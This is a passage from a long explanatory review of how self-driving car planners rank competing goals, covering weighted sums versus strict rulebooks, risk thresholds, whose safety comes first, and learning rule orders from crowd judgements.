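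In a single traffic scene, weights can succeed without such measures, because only certain trade-offs are available there. Suppose that each unit by which the car breaks a rule brings a benefit $b$ elsewhere, such as a shorter trip. With a penalty proportional to the violation $s$, the net cost is $ws - bs$, which is lowest at $s = 0$ as long as $w$ is greater than $b$. With a squared penalty, the net cost is $ws^2 - bs$, which is lowest at:

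$$s = \frac{b}{2w}$$

The violation stays above zero for every finite weight, and doubling the weight only halves it. W-SQP's squared penalties therefore can't reproduce a strict order when there is something to gain by breaking a rule.

*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For penalties proportional to the violation, it also shows how to calculate which weights reproduce the strict order in a given scene. The proof assumes that any mixture of two possible trajectories is also possible. This is only approximately true of driving, because mixing a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can produce a path that hits it.

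Engineers usually give each tier a much larger weight than the one below, such as 100, 10 and 1. But in nine of the eleven types of scene that the researchers could calibrate, the calculated weights were nearly equal across tiers. Each weight has to exceed the benefit of breaking its rule, and breaking a less important rule doesn't necessarily bring a smaller benefit. In some scenes, comfort needed a weight of about 89, but the usual scheme gave it 10, so lower-ranked performance goals overrode it.

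The correct weights also kept changing. No single set worked at every sampled moment of a drive, and half of the sets had stopped working by the next sample. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest a weighted sum with a monitor that switches to the slower exact method when the weights fail, but their monitor detected only some of the failures.

### Would a strictly safe car ever move?

The strict order itself may be wrong, although matching it has counted as success so far. In the double-line example, it would send the car into the oncoming lane for several seconds to avoid touching a cardboard box at walking pace. If any gain in safety outweighs any loss of progress, the car should also never start a journey, because driving at 29 mph is slightly safer than driving at 30, 28 is safer than 29, and staying parked is safer still.

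If the top rule measures risk finely enough, comfort and travel time will almost never affect the decision. These lower goals matter only when trajectories are equally safe, and Xiao and colleagues point out that two continuous scores are very unlikely to be exactly equal.

Real rulebooks avoid this partly through the way engineers write the scores. For example, Censi and colleagues score clearance from a stationary vehicle as:

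$$\max(0, C_0 - l)$$

Here $l$ is the distance to the vehicle and $C_0$ is the required distance. All trajectories that leave enough room score zero, so the car can use lower rules to choose among them. This works well when the car knows where everything is. When sensor readings are uncertain and people are unpredictable, almost any movement carries some chance of a violation, so the average score is rarely exactly zero.

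Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, addresses this by setting an acceptable level of risk for each rule. If $q$ is the risk of a way of driving and $\gamma$ is the threshold, only the excess counts:

$$e = \max(0, q - \gamma)$$

Suppose a trip carries a collision risk of 0.4 in a million at 20 mph, 0.9 at 30 mph and 1.6 at 40 mph, and the threshold is 1 in a million. Staying parked, driving at 20 and driving at 30 all keep the risk below the threshold, so the car ignores the differences in risk between them and drives at 30, which takes the least time.

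Another fix, ignoring small differences in risk between two trajectories, can make the planner's choices circular. Suppose it ignores differences below 1.5 in a million, and three trajectories have risks of 1, 2 and 3 in a million and take 30, 20 and 10 minutes. The planner prefers the 20-minute trip to the 30-minute one because it is faster and the difference in risk is below the threshold. It prefers the 10-minute trip to the 20-minute one for the same reason. But it prefers the 30-minute trip to the 10-minute one, because their risks differ by 2 in a million. Wongpiromsarn's fixed threshold prevents such cycles.

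The threshold doesn't remove the objection completely. If every option is above it, as when a car is already on a motorway in thick fog, the planner minimises the excess, and tiny gains in safety again outweigh everything ranked below safety. That may be acceptable in an emergency, when progress matters less, but it would be a poor rule for a car that was often slightly above the threshold.

The right threshold also depends on how often the car applies it. If a limit of one fatal crash in a million applied separately to each three-second plan, a car at the limit would have a fatal crash about every 830 hours. Matching the estimated human rate of one fatal crash per million hours would require a limit of about one in 1.2 billion per plan.

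Engineers also have to decide how to summarise uncertain outcomes as a single risk. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 1% chance of a collision at 10 metres per second and otherwise ends safely. The average impact speed is only 0.1 metres per second, which makes a serious crash look negligible. The worst case is 10 metres per second, but a limit on the worst case would forbid almost all driving, since a crash is nearly always possible. A compromise is to average over the worst 5% of outcomes, which gives 2 metres per second here. Wongpiromsarn uses this kind of average, called conditional value at risk, in a simulation of merging onto a motorway.

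The method finds the driving policies that meet the highest-priority rule's threshold, then applies the next rule to those policies. It can stop early and report how far its answer might be from the best one, but to guarantee that figure, engineers must know in advance how quickly risk can change when the car drives slightly differently. This is hard to establish in traffic, where a small change in steering can turn a near miss into a collision.

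A car can also rank groups of rules instead of single rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests with ranked rules, groups rules of similar importance and ranks the groups. Their order can vary with the driving context and be adjusted to fit people's choices. Within a group, weights can allow trade-offs. For example, a little extra clearance from a parked car and a shorter delay might share a group, weighted so that the car wouldn't wait ten minutes to gain two centimetres. Avoiding injury would stay in a higher group.

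Grouping rules reduces the number of strict comparisons, but any improvement in a higher group still outweighs any loss in a lower one. If injury ranked in a higher group than delay, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of injury would justify any delay. Grouping therefore works best for the lower-ranked rules, with a threshold on the serious risks above them.

Choosing a threshold also requires weighing one goal against another, which a strict order seemed to avoid. In the lawnmower example, where a collision was 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake when the chance of a collision exceeds 0.1%. A rulebook with a threshold of 0.1% would make the car brake in the same cases without using the number 1,000, but whoever chose that threshold would have had to weigh collisions against needless stops. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability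 should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers.

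## Should the passenger's safety come first?

A threshold on serious risk has to specify whose risk it limits. "Safety first" can mean that the car protects its passengers before anyone else, gives everyone's safety equal weight, or protects people outside first because they are more exposed.

Overtaking a cyclist on a narrow two-way road shows the difference. The table gives invented numbers of serious injuries per 100 million overtakes. Passing close to the cyclist keeps the car away from oncoming traffic, while staying behind the cyclist risks a rear-end collision.

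| What the car does | Passengers injured | Cyclists injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close, within its lane | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Passes wide, partly in the oncoming lane | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stays behind the cyclist | 6 | 1 | 7 |

A passenger-first car passes close, a car that weighs everyone equally passes wide, and a car that puts outsiders first stays behind. Some evidence supports the risk of being hit from behind. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that other vehicles rear-ended automated cars 4.8 times as often as they rear-ended human-driven ones.

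Gilpin's thesis refers specifically to the passenger's safety. In the conference paper, Gilpin mentions in passing that a car should work out which objects threaten "passenger (or pedestrian) safety", but keeps the same deliberately vague list of priorities. Gilpin left representing or learning ethical dilemmas to future work.

None of the four goals mentions pedestrians or anyone else outside the car. In Tempe, Herzberg was the person in danger, but Gilpin's safety rule responded to her only as a large moving object that might threaten the passenger.

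### The passenger first

One argument for putting passengers first is that they give up control of the car, so the company that runs it owes them protection as customers. But a taxi driver has much the same duty and still may not drive along the pavement to avoid a crash. The duty to protect a customer doesn't include permission to move the danger onto strangers. Strict priority for passengers would allow this, because any gain for them would outweigh any loss to others. In the table, passing close instead of wide spares two passengers and injures nine more cyclists.

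The argument from public acceptance is harder to dismiss. If self-driving cars prevent many crashes but people refuse to ride in one that might sacrifice them, a car that puts its passengers first could save more lives than a fairer one because more people would buy it.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, studied this question in six online surveys of US residents. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In another survey of 451 people, only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

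People approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but were less keen to buy one. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy different cars. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Another 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The version that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

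Respondents also disliked regulation, the usual remedy when everyone wants others to make a sacrifice. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a rule requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that, by delaying the adoption of safer cars, such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents.

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, passenger-first cars would kill 200, and cars that minimise deaths would kill 190. A one-year delay in replacing human drivers would then cause 800 more deaths, and the cars that minimise deaths would take 80 years to save that many extra lives.

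That calculation depends on people acting as they said they would. The respondents answered in 2015 about cars they had never used, in scenarios where death was certain. Bonnefon and colleagues thought attitudes might change. A robotaxi passenger also makes a smaller decision than a car buyer and may never ask how the car would behave in a dilemma.

People who don't buy the cars have to accept them too. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned 325 people, mostly young women, to judge crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car had to kill either its one passenger or one, two, five or ten pedestrians.

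Participants in the pedestrian role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger role the least, whatever the number of pedestrians. Support for sacrificing the passenger rose in all three roles as that number grew. In a later experiment, Mayer and colleagues used indirect questions and found no sign that people were only trying to look good. A survey of buyers therefore measures one side of a conflict of interest. If acceptance is a reason to favour passengers, the views of people who walk and cycle near the cars matter too.

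### Everyone equally

The argument for giving everyone's safety equal weight is that an injury is just as serious when it happens to someone outside the car. The car would add up the expected injuries to everyone from each trajectory and choose the trajectory with the lowest total.

This already gives exposed people a lot of protection. If a collision has a 30% chance of seriously injuring a cyclist and a 1% chance of injuring the passenger, the cyclist accounts for almost all the expected harm. The car will put a high priority on avoiding that collision, even without a special rule for cyclists.

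*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018), the largest study of public opinion on these questions, offers some indirect support for equal weight. It collected 39.61 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' age and number, and whether they were in the car or on the road.

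The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak, and about equally weak in each of the three groups of countries that Awad and colleagues identified. The researchers thought it was too weak to matter much for policy.

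The website gave visitors no way to ask for equal treatment. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the US and UK similar questions and let about half of them choose "treat equally". Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was also the most common answer when the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, and on every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

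In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues from the Moral Machine team objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors, who had set a slider for each factor after making their choices. For passengers against pedestrians, the most common setting was the midpoint. Most of the disagreement concerned other factors, such as age, where these visitors still favoured the young. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore produced the same result for passengers and pedestrians, which makes it more credible than either result alone. However, the visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries.

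*Machine Ethics*, a critique of the Moral Machine, argues that ethics doesn't consist in copying the majority. That is right, whether the majority favors equality or saving the young. Surveys can show which rules people would resent, but not which are fair.

"Equal" also has more than one meaning. A car could count every injury the same, or it could try to give everyone the same level of risk. A manoeuvre that injures five cyclists and one passenger has the same total as one that injures three of each, but it spreads the danger much less evenly.

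The main objection to adding up injuries is that it can shift the harm from someone else's journey onto a bystander. Suppose a car can avoid a crash that would kill its two passengers only by mounting the pavement and killing one person. Minimising total injuries would require the car to do so, although that person had nothing to do with the trip.

### People outside the car first

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving addressed this question in 2017. Under its rules, as Awad and colleagues report them, people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who aren't involved. The commission also ranked human life above animal life and prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

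The principle is that passengers should bear the dangers of a journey because they benefit from it and have a steel frame, seat belts and airbags to protect them, while a pedestrian has no protection.

In the UK's Highway Code, Rule H1 gives the most responsibility for reducing danger to the road users who can do the most harm, and Rule H2 covers when drivers should give way to pedestrians. These rules govern driving before a crash becomes unavoidable, so following them seldom involves sacrificing anyone.

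In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned part of this hierarchy into a check for a model that converts camera images into throttle and steering commands. The check tests whether the car gives way. If a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing, for example, the car has to start slowing down. Two other checks cover speed and following distance. During training, the model gets +1 for each rule it keeps and −1 for each it breaks, averaged over the rules that apply, plus a small bonus. On simulated data that the model hadn't trained on, the best version passed 97.6% of the checks, up from 92.9%, and never failed the one for giving way.

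However, the three checks have equal weight. If all three apply and the model fails one, it scores about 0.37, whether it drove slightly too fast or failed to slow for a pedestrian. The method therefore teaches the model a duty to give way but does not rank it above the other duties, although the Code's hierarchy is about who bears the most responsibility.

An outsiders-first rule is hard to apply because it requires deciding who created the risk. A robotaxi passenger isn't driving. A pedestrian who steps out against a red light has helped create the danger, and so has the driver of an oncoming car. Mayer and colleagues read the German rule as protecting pedestrians in general, but it is less clear how it would apply to someone crossing away from any crosswalk, as Herzberg was.

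Public opinion doesn't settle this. When Bigman and Gray used the more neutral wording, 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues found that respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally.

Always putting people outside the car first is as unreasonable as always putting passengers first. The car would have to accept any danger to its passengers, including a child in the back seat, to make people outside even slightly safer. The German rule is narrower and easier to defend. It prohibits saving passengers by sacrificing a bystander, but it doesn't require the car to minimise the risk to outsiders regardless of the danger to passengers.

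### Small risks on every journey

Most of this evidence concerns crashes in which somebody is certain to die. A car will rarely face one, and when it does, it won't be able to predict the outcomes with certainty. In the Moral Machine, the car always identified an elderly pedestrian correctly and predicted who would die, but Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle and bicycle.

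In ordinary driving, a car constantly shifts small amounts of risk from one person to another as it decides how much room to leave a cyclist, how fast to pass a school, and how long to wait before turning across traffic. If a fleet made 100 million overtakes a year with the risks in the table, passing close would injure nine more cyclists each year than passing wide, even though no car would have chosen whom to hit.

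These decisions also come up often enough for engineers to measure their effects and correct them, which they can't do for a dilemma that a fleet meets once in ten years.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts from universities and industry about a case in which a self-driving car taking someone to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. A double yellow line prohibits overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.

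The experts treated safety as non-negotiable and obeying the law as conditional. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, explicitly said that the car should stay behind. Suryana and colleagues cite six who thought it should overtake. The experts were asked what would happen next, and only some volunteered what should happen, so these figures don't cover the views of all 18.

Experts who put safety first still disagreed about what the car should do. One thought staying behind the cyclist was safer because it avoided a risky manoeuvre. Others thought overtaking was safer because a long delay disrupts traffic, and several mentioned that a car following closely makes a cyclist uncomfortable. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a fixed hierarchy of reasons would be hard to build into a car. But the experts disagreed partly about facts, and better injury data could resolve that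 part without changing anyone's priorities.

One expert wanted pedestrians and people in vehicles to get the same consideration, and another said that safety had to cover both passengers and other road users. The interviewers asked all the experts to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but left the answers for a later paper. Those rankings would be more useful here than another survey about brake failure.

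A related project turns the same situation into a calculation. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score each trajectory from 0 to 1 from three points of view. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car following for long. The total score of a trajectory $T$ is:

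$$S(T) = B\,(w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + w_3S_3)$$

$S_1$ to $S_3$ are the three parties' scores, and $w_1$ to $w_3$ are their weights, which add up to 1. The factor $B$ is highest when the weights are equal and falls to zero if any party has no weight. It is meant to stop the car from ignoring anyone. But $B$ depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and, unless it is zero, can't change which trajectory the car chooses.

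The researchers compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, overtaking at a small distance ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Small changes in the weights could change which option ranked first.

The closest pass won, which would surprise most people who think safety is non-negotiable. The formulas suggest why it did. With distance in metres and time in seconds, coming one metre too close to the cyclist lowers the distance part of the score from 1 to 0.82, while following for ten seconds too long lowers the time part to 0.14. Each party's score is also averaged over the whole trajectory, so if a close pass halves the cyclist's score for two seconds out of twenty, the average is still 0.95, even though those two seconds contain nearly all the danger.

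The method makes such choices visible, so others can challenge them. But its weighted sum lets a driver's impatience offset danger to a cyclist, and it has no score for the passenger's safety. A better version would set a threshold on each person's chance of injury and use the weights only for lesser goals.

### What official bodies require

UK law on human drivers doesn't favour people inside the car over people outside it, or the reverse. Reed and colleagues explain that driving is legally dangerous if it falls far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver and such a driver would see the danger. Danger here includes a risk of injury to "any person".

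The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to self-driving cars. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without those cars. This standard doesn't specify how to weigh risk to a passenger against risk to a cyclist, but it fits badly with a strict passenger-first rule, because a careful driver doesn't squeeze past a cyclist to get slightly more room from oncoming traffic.

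UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk both to the people in the car and to other road users. UN guidelines from 2023 also use models of a competent and careful driver as a benchmark, for example when another vehicle cuts in or the one ahead brakes. Suryana and colleagues point out that everybody benefits from avoiding crashes in these situations. A car could therefore do well against the benchmark whichever of the three meanings of "safety first" its designers chose.

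A European Commission expert group came closer to addressing the question in 2020. According to Reed and colleagues, its minimum requirement is that automated cars should not increase physical harm to their users or to other road users, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. If that limit applies to each group separately, a manufacturer can't offset extra injuries to cyclists with a larger safety gain for passengers.

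Suppose the car must injure no more people than careful human drivers would, and that their rate is four passengers and five cyclists per 100 million overtakes. Passing close exceeds the cyclist limit because it injures 12, and staying behind exceeds the passenger limit because it injures six. Only passing wide meets both limits. But if human drivers usually pass too close and injure 12 cyclists, a limit based on average driving would allow the car to do the same.

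## Can a shared order of priorities be learned from people's judgements?

Safety standards leave much of the ranking of goals open, and Censi and colleagues wanted public debate to settle the most important parts. Another approach is to show many people examples of driving, ask which they find more reasonable, and look for the order of rules that best explains their answers.

### Forty thousand judgements

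The first public data of this kind for driving came from the self-driving car company Motional. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) describes 92 simulated traffic scenes and 576 trajectories through them. Annotators watched videos of two trajectories through the same scene and picked the more reasonable one. Sixty-five annotators made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. They were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America.

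To turn the votes into one answer per pair, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every trajectory a score. If trajectories $x$ and $y$ have scores $s_x$ and $s_y$, the model estimates the share of people who prefer $x$ as:

$$\frac{s_x}{s_x + s_y}$$

The trajectory with the higher score counts as the crowd's choice.

Without seeing the votes, experts wrote 14 driving rules with violation scores and ranked them in a rulebook. They left a few rules unranked, so the rulebook gave no preference for 118 of the pairs. On the others, it matched the crowd's choice 78.9% of the time. The median annotator matched the crowd's choice on 84.1% of pairs, but this figure is slightly inflated because the annotators' own votes helped determine that choice.

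Helou and colleagues also trained several models to predict the crowd's choice from the 14 violation scores, and tested them on scenes they had not trained on. The table compares two of these models with the rulebook, which here uses a small decision tree to settle the pairs it can't rank. The winner got at most 60% of the votes in "divided" pairs and more than 90% in "near-unanimous" pairs.

| Method | All pairs | Divided pairs | Near-unanimous pairs |
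|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

Logistic regression adds up the differences in violation scores, using weights learned from the votes. A random forest takes a majority vote among many decision trees, which makes its choices hard to explain. The rulebook did about as well as logistic regression, even though its order wasn't learned from votes, so the experts' priorities were a good first guess.

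Disagreement among people explains only some of the rulebook's errors. The rulebook with its decision tree got about 100 of the 763 near-unanimous pairs wrong, which is more than a quarter of all its mistakes. On those pairs, people clearly shared a preference that the rules or their order failed to capture.

### A better score with a worse priority

Overall agreement counts every pair equally, so it is a poor way to learn the top of a hierarchy. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that collision as better, because its highest rule was to avoid pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

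The random forest was the most accurate method in the table, but it got one of the most important comparisons wrong. About 14% of the pairs involved a collision, so a model could gain more accuracy by improving its predictions about clearance and lane position than by judging the collision pairs correctly. Giving collisions more weight in training would help, but someone would have to choose that weight. It would be simpler to set the highest priority by hand and learn the rest from people's judgements.

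The votes were more useful for correcting individual rules. In one scene, the rulebook ranked a car higher for changing lanes to stay further from pedestrians who were off the road. None of the 14 annotators preferred that car, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the rule might require too much clearance. In another scene, 33 of 34 people preferred a car that passed closer to pedestrians on the road to one that passed further away but much faster, which suggested that the required distance should grow more steeply with speed. The votes also suggested that some rules were missing, including one for giving way at crosswalks.

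The data provide little evidence about the lower part of Gilpin's hierarchy, though, because none of the 14 rules covers passenger comfort or an efficient route. Helou and colleagues note that people find it hard to judge comfort and speed from a simulation. The scenes were all sunny and had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and some videos did not show clearly whether a collision had occurred.

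### Searching for a better order

Fourteen rules can be put in a strict order in $14!$ ways, or about 87 billion. If a rulebook may also leave pairs of rules unranked, each pair has three possible relations, and the number of rulebooks is at most:

$$3^{n(n-1)/2}$$

For $n = 14$, that is about $2.6 \times 10^{43}$, although many of those combinations contradict themselves.

These numbers overstate the difficulty. An ideal yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, so 37 perfect answers could in principle identify one strict order of 14 rules. Real comparisons provide less information, because people disagree and the trajectories in the data broke four rules on average, so a vote rarely compares just two rules. Collisions and close passes of pedestrians were also much rarer than violations of vehicle clearance, so the data contain the least evidence about the rules that matter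 most.

*ScenicRules* reduces the search by ranking groups of rules. Its 19 rules have more than $10^{35}$ possible orders. For the crowd's data, it uses five groups, in this default order:

1. Immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions
2. Staying on the correct part of the road
3. Rules that make traffic safer and smoother
4. Predictability to other road users
5. Precautions against possible future dangers

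It leaves out comfort and progress because the data can't support them. Five groups can be strictly ranked in only 120 ways, and fixing immediate safety at the top leaves 24.

The learning method starts from the default order and tries swapping each pair of groups. It keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the votes, then repeats until no swap helps. There are few enough orders to test them all, but doing so gave no better result.

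The default order agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs. Tuning the order separately for each scene raised agreement to 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could swap places, and to 86.0% when any two groups could.

The tuned figures measure how well the orders fit votes that the method had already used. The appendix describes an algorithm that picks an order by its agreement with a labelled data set, but it doesn't describe any separate pairs for testing the result. The algorithm replaces the default only with an order that scores higher, so its score on the labelled pairs can't fall below the default's.

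The gain is also small given that the search was run separately in 92 scenes. Five percentage points of 1,682 pairs is 84 pairs, or less than one per scene. If one swap reversed the rulebook's answer on five pairs in every scene, and the old and new answers were equally likely to match the crowd on each pair, keeping the higher-scoring order would still gain 0.94 pairs per scene on average. Chance alone could therefore produce a gain of this size, though that doesn't mean it did.

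A fair test would choose the order using some of a scene's pairs and score it on the others. A harder test would use new scenes, where the car has no votes to learn from and must infer the order from the situation. *ScenicRules* suggests some orders that depend on the situation, such as ranking progress above staying on the correct side of the road for an ambulance on duty, or giving precautions a higher priority when the brakes are weak. The researchers proposed these from their own reasoning and didn't test them against the crowd's votes.

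In the same paper, the researchers did use separate test data when they tuned the rules' thresholds, such as the clearance required from another vehicle. Agreement rose from 80.9% to 81.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs. Changing a definition had a larger effect. When the researchers counted the car as on the correct side of the road as long as its centre was, the rulebook's choice changed on 69 pairs and agreement fell by two percentage points.

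### When the pedestrians approach the car

A program could learn the wrong priorities from annotators' votes even when the votes are correct. In one tuned scene, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default rulebook ranks clearance above predictability, which favours evasive manoeuvres such as a lane change. Most annotators preferred the car to keep its course, so the tuning algorithm ranked predictability above clearance in that scene.

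*ScenicRules* suggests another explanation, that the annotators cared who had caused the danger. The pedestrians had closed the gap, so the annotators may not have blamed the car for being near them. If so, the problem was the clearance rule, not the order of priorities. The rule needed to distinguish a car that drives too close to people from a car that people walk up to.

The two explanations imply different behaviour when a car's own path takes it too close to someone standing still. The car should also hold its course here if predictability matters more than clearance, but it should move away if responsibility matters. Showing people this scene would help to tell the explanations apart.

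Ranking responsibility above avoiding injury would be dangerous. A person who steps in front of a car may be at fault, but the car should still brake. The annotators judged a loss of clearance, so their answer doesn't show what they would have wanted if the car had been about to hit the pedestrians.

Helou and colleagues recommend that future annotators comment on each choice. A comment such as "the pedestrians walked towards the car" would have been more informative here than another vote, although people can't always explain their choices accurately.

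### Two explanations for the same answers

Comparisons can also fail to show whether people follow an order at all. Suppose a car passing a cyclist has one rule to leave enough room and another to avoid delay. The table gives invented scores for four comparisons. The strict order puts room first. The weighted sum gives 20 penalty points for each metre of missing room and one for each second of delay.

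| Comparison | Trajectory A | Trajectory B | Strict order | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough room, 5 s late | 0.5 m too close, on time | A | A (5 points to 10) |
| 2 | 0.2 m too close, 8 s late | 1 m too close, 2 s late | A | A (12 to 22) |
| 3 | 0.5 m too close, 3 s late | 0.5 m too close, 6 s late | A | A (13 to 16) |
| 4 | Enough room, 30 s late | 0.1 m too close, on time | A | B (30 to 2) |

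Someone who chooses A in the first three comparisons could be following either method. The fourth comparison distinguishes the two methods because B involves a tiny loss on the higher rule and A a large loss on the lower one, so a person who chooses B is not following the strict order.

Choosing A would be less conclusive, because it would rule out a weight of 20 but a weight of 301 would fit all four answers. As with capped and rounded scores, a large enough weight can always reproduce the strict order, because any finite set of comparisons contains only limited trade-offs. Comparisons can therefore refute a strict order but can never rule out every weighted sum. This may not matter much for a car. If people would accept any delay a car is likely to face in order to give a cyclist ten more centimetres, a planner could behave the same way using either a strict order or a large weight.

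If the person chooses B in the fourth comparison, their answers fit both a weighted sum and a strict order that ignores differences of less than, say, 20 centimetres. A fifth comparison could distinguish the two. In it, A leaves enough room but arrives 200 seconds late, while B passes half a metre too close but arrives on time. The strict order still ranks A higher, even with its threshold. The weighted sum ranks B higher, because every weight that fits the first four answers is between 10 and 300 points per metre.

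In one real comparison of this type from the crowd's data, one car drove far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rule against driving on the wrong side ranked higher in the experts' rulebook, but all 14 annotators preferred the car that strayed. Helou and colleagues suggest that a rulebook could ignore small violations of a higher rule, with the threshold learned from data.

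That vote is strong evidence against the experts' order as written, but it doesn't show what should replace it. A threshold, a weighted sum or the opposite order of the two rules would each explain the vote. The researchers would also need to test the reverse case, where one car is far onto the wrong side of the road and the other is slightly too close to a vehicle. If people avoided the large violation in both cases, neither strict order of the two rules could be right without a threshold.

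### Inferring the order directly

*ScenicRules* takes rules that engineers have already written and searches through possible orders for them. In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) tried to infer both the goals and their order from comparisons alone.

Their method assumes that a person checks the goals in turn and moves to the next only if the current one shows no significant difference. Let $d_i$ be the advantage of option $x$ over option $y$ on goal $i$. The probability that $x$ counts as significantly better on that goal is:

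$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(d_i - \varepsilon_i)}}$$

The threshold $\varepsilon_i$ is how large the advantage must be before it is more likely than not to count, and $\alpha_i$ sets how consistent the person is. If $q_i$ is the probability that neither option is significantly better on goal $i$, the probability of choosing $x$ with two goals is:

$$p_1 + q_1p_2$$

The person can choose $x$ because it wins on the first goal, or because the options tie on the first goal and $x$ wins on the second. The program adjusts the goals and thresholds to make people's choices as probable as possible. The same calculation sets the order of the goals, putting first whichever goal fits best there.

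Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first priority was for a patient's average white blood cell count to reach a safe level, and their second was for the tumour to be small. From 1,000 comparisons, the method learned to predict new choices with 92.4% accuracy, against 89.1% for a similar method with a single reward. When the researchers generated the choices from a weighted sum, the method scored 96.9% and the single-reward method scored 97.0%.

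The ordered model can therefore predict better when people do follow an order, though its advantage was only about three points, with a similar spread between runs. It loses almost no accuracy when they don't. Because it predicts well in both cases, its accuracy alone can't show whether people follow an order.

A test on real decisions is more persuasive because the true procedure was partly known. Hüyük and colleagues used about 2.45 million comparisons implied by the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Under the single-reward method, a large enough benefit from a transplant could outweigh any difference in need between two patients. The ordered method put need first, and no benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than 65 days. This order matches US practice, where hospitals offer livers to the sickest patients first and doctors consider the benefit when they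 accept or reject an offer.

Driving has no such known procedure to check against. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, studied how drivers combine safety and progress, using drone recordings of 1,667 encounters at a junction, 2,441 at roundabouts and 288 at crosswalks. For each choice to wait or go, they looked for a weight on safety that would make it the best choice. They also looked for a safety level above which the driver would consider only progress.

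The researchers found a suitable weight for every choice. They found a suitable threshold for 57% to 100% of choices, depending on the place and on how they assumed drivers anticipate each other. The perfect fit is only weak evidence for weighted sums, because they can explain any choice.

One of their examples shows how little a single choice reveals. A driver waits to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If $w$ is the weight on safety and $1 - w$ the weight on progress, waiting is the better choice when:

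$$0.5w + 0.1(1-w) \geq -0.9w + (1-w)$$

Any $w$ from about 0.39 to 1 satisfies this. Any threshold from −0.9 upwards also fits, out of a possible range of −1 to 1. Sarkar and colleagues call the problem "inherently under-specified" for a related reason, since different assumptions about how drivers reason can explain the same behaviour.

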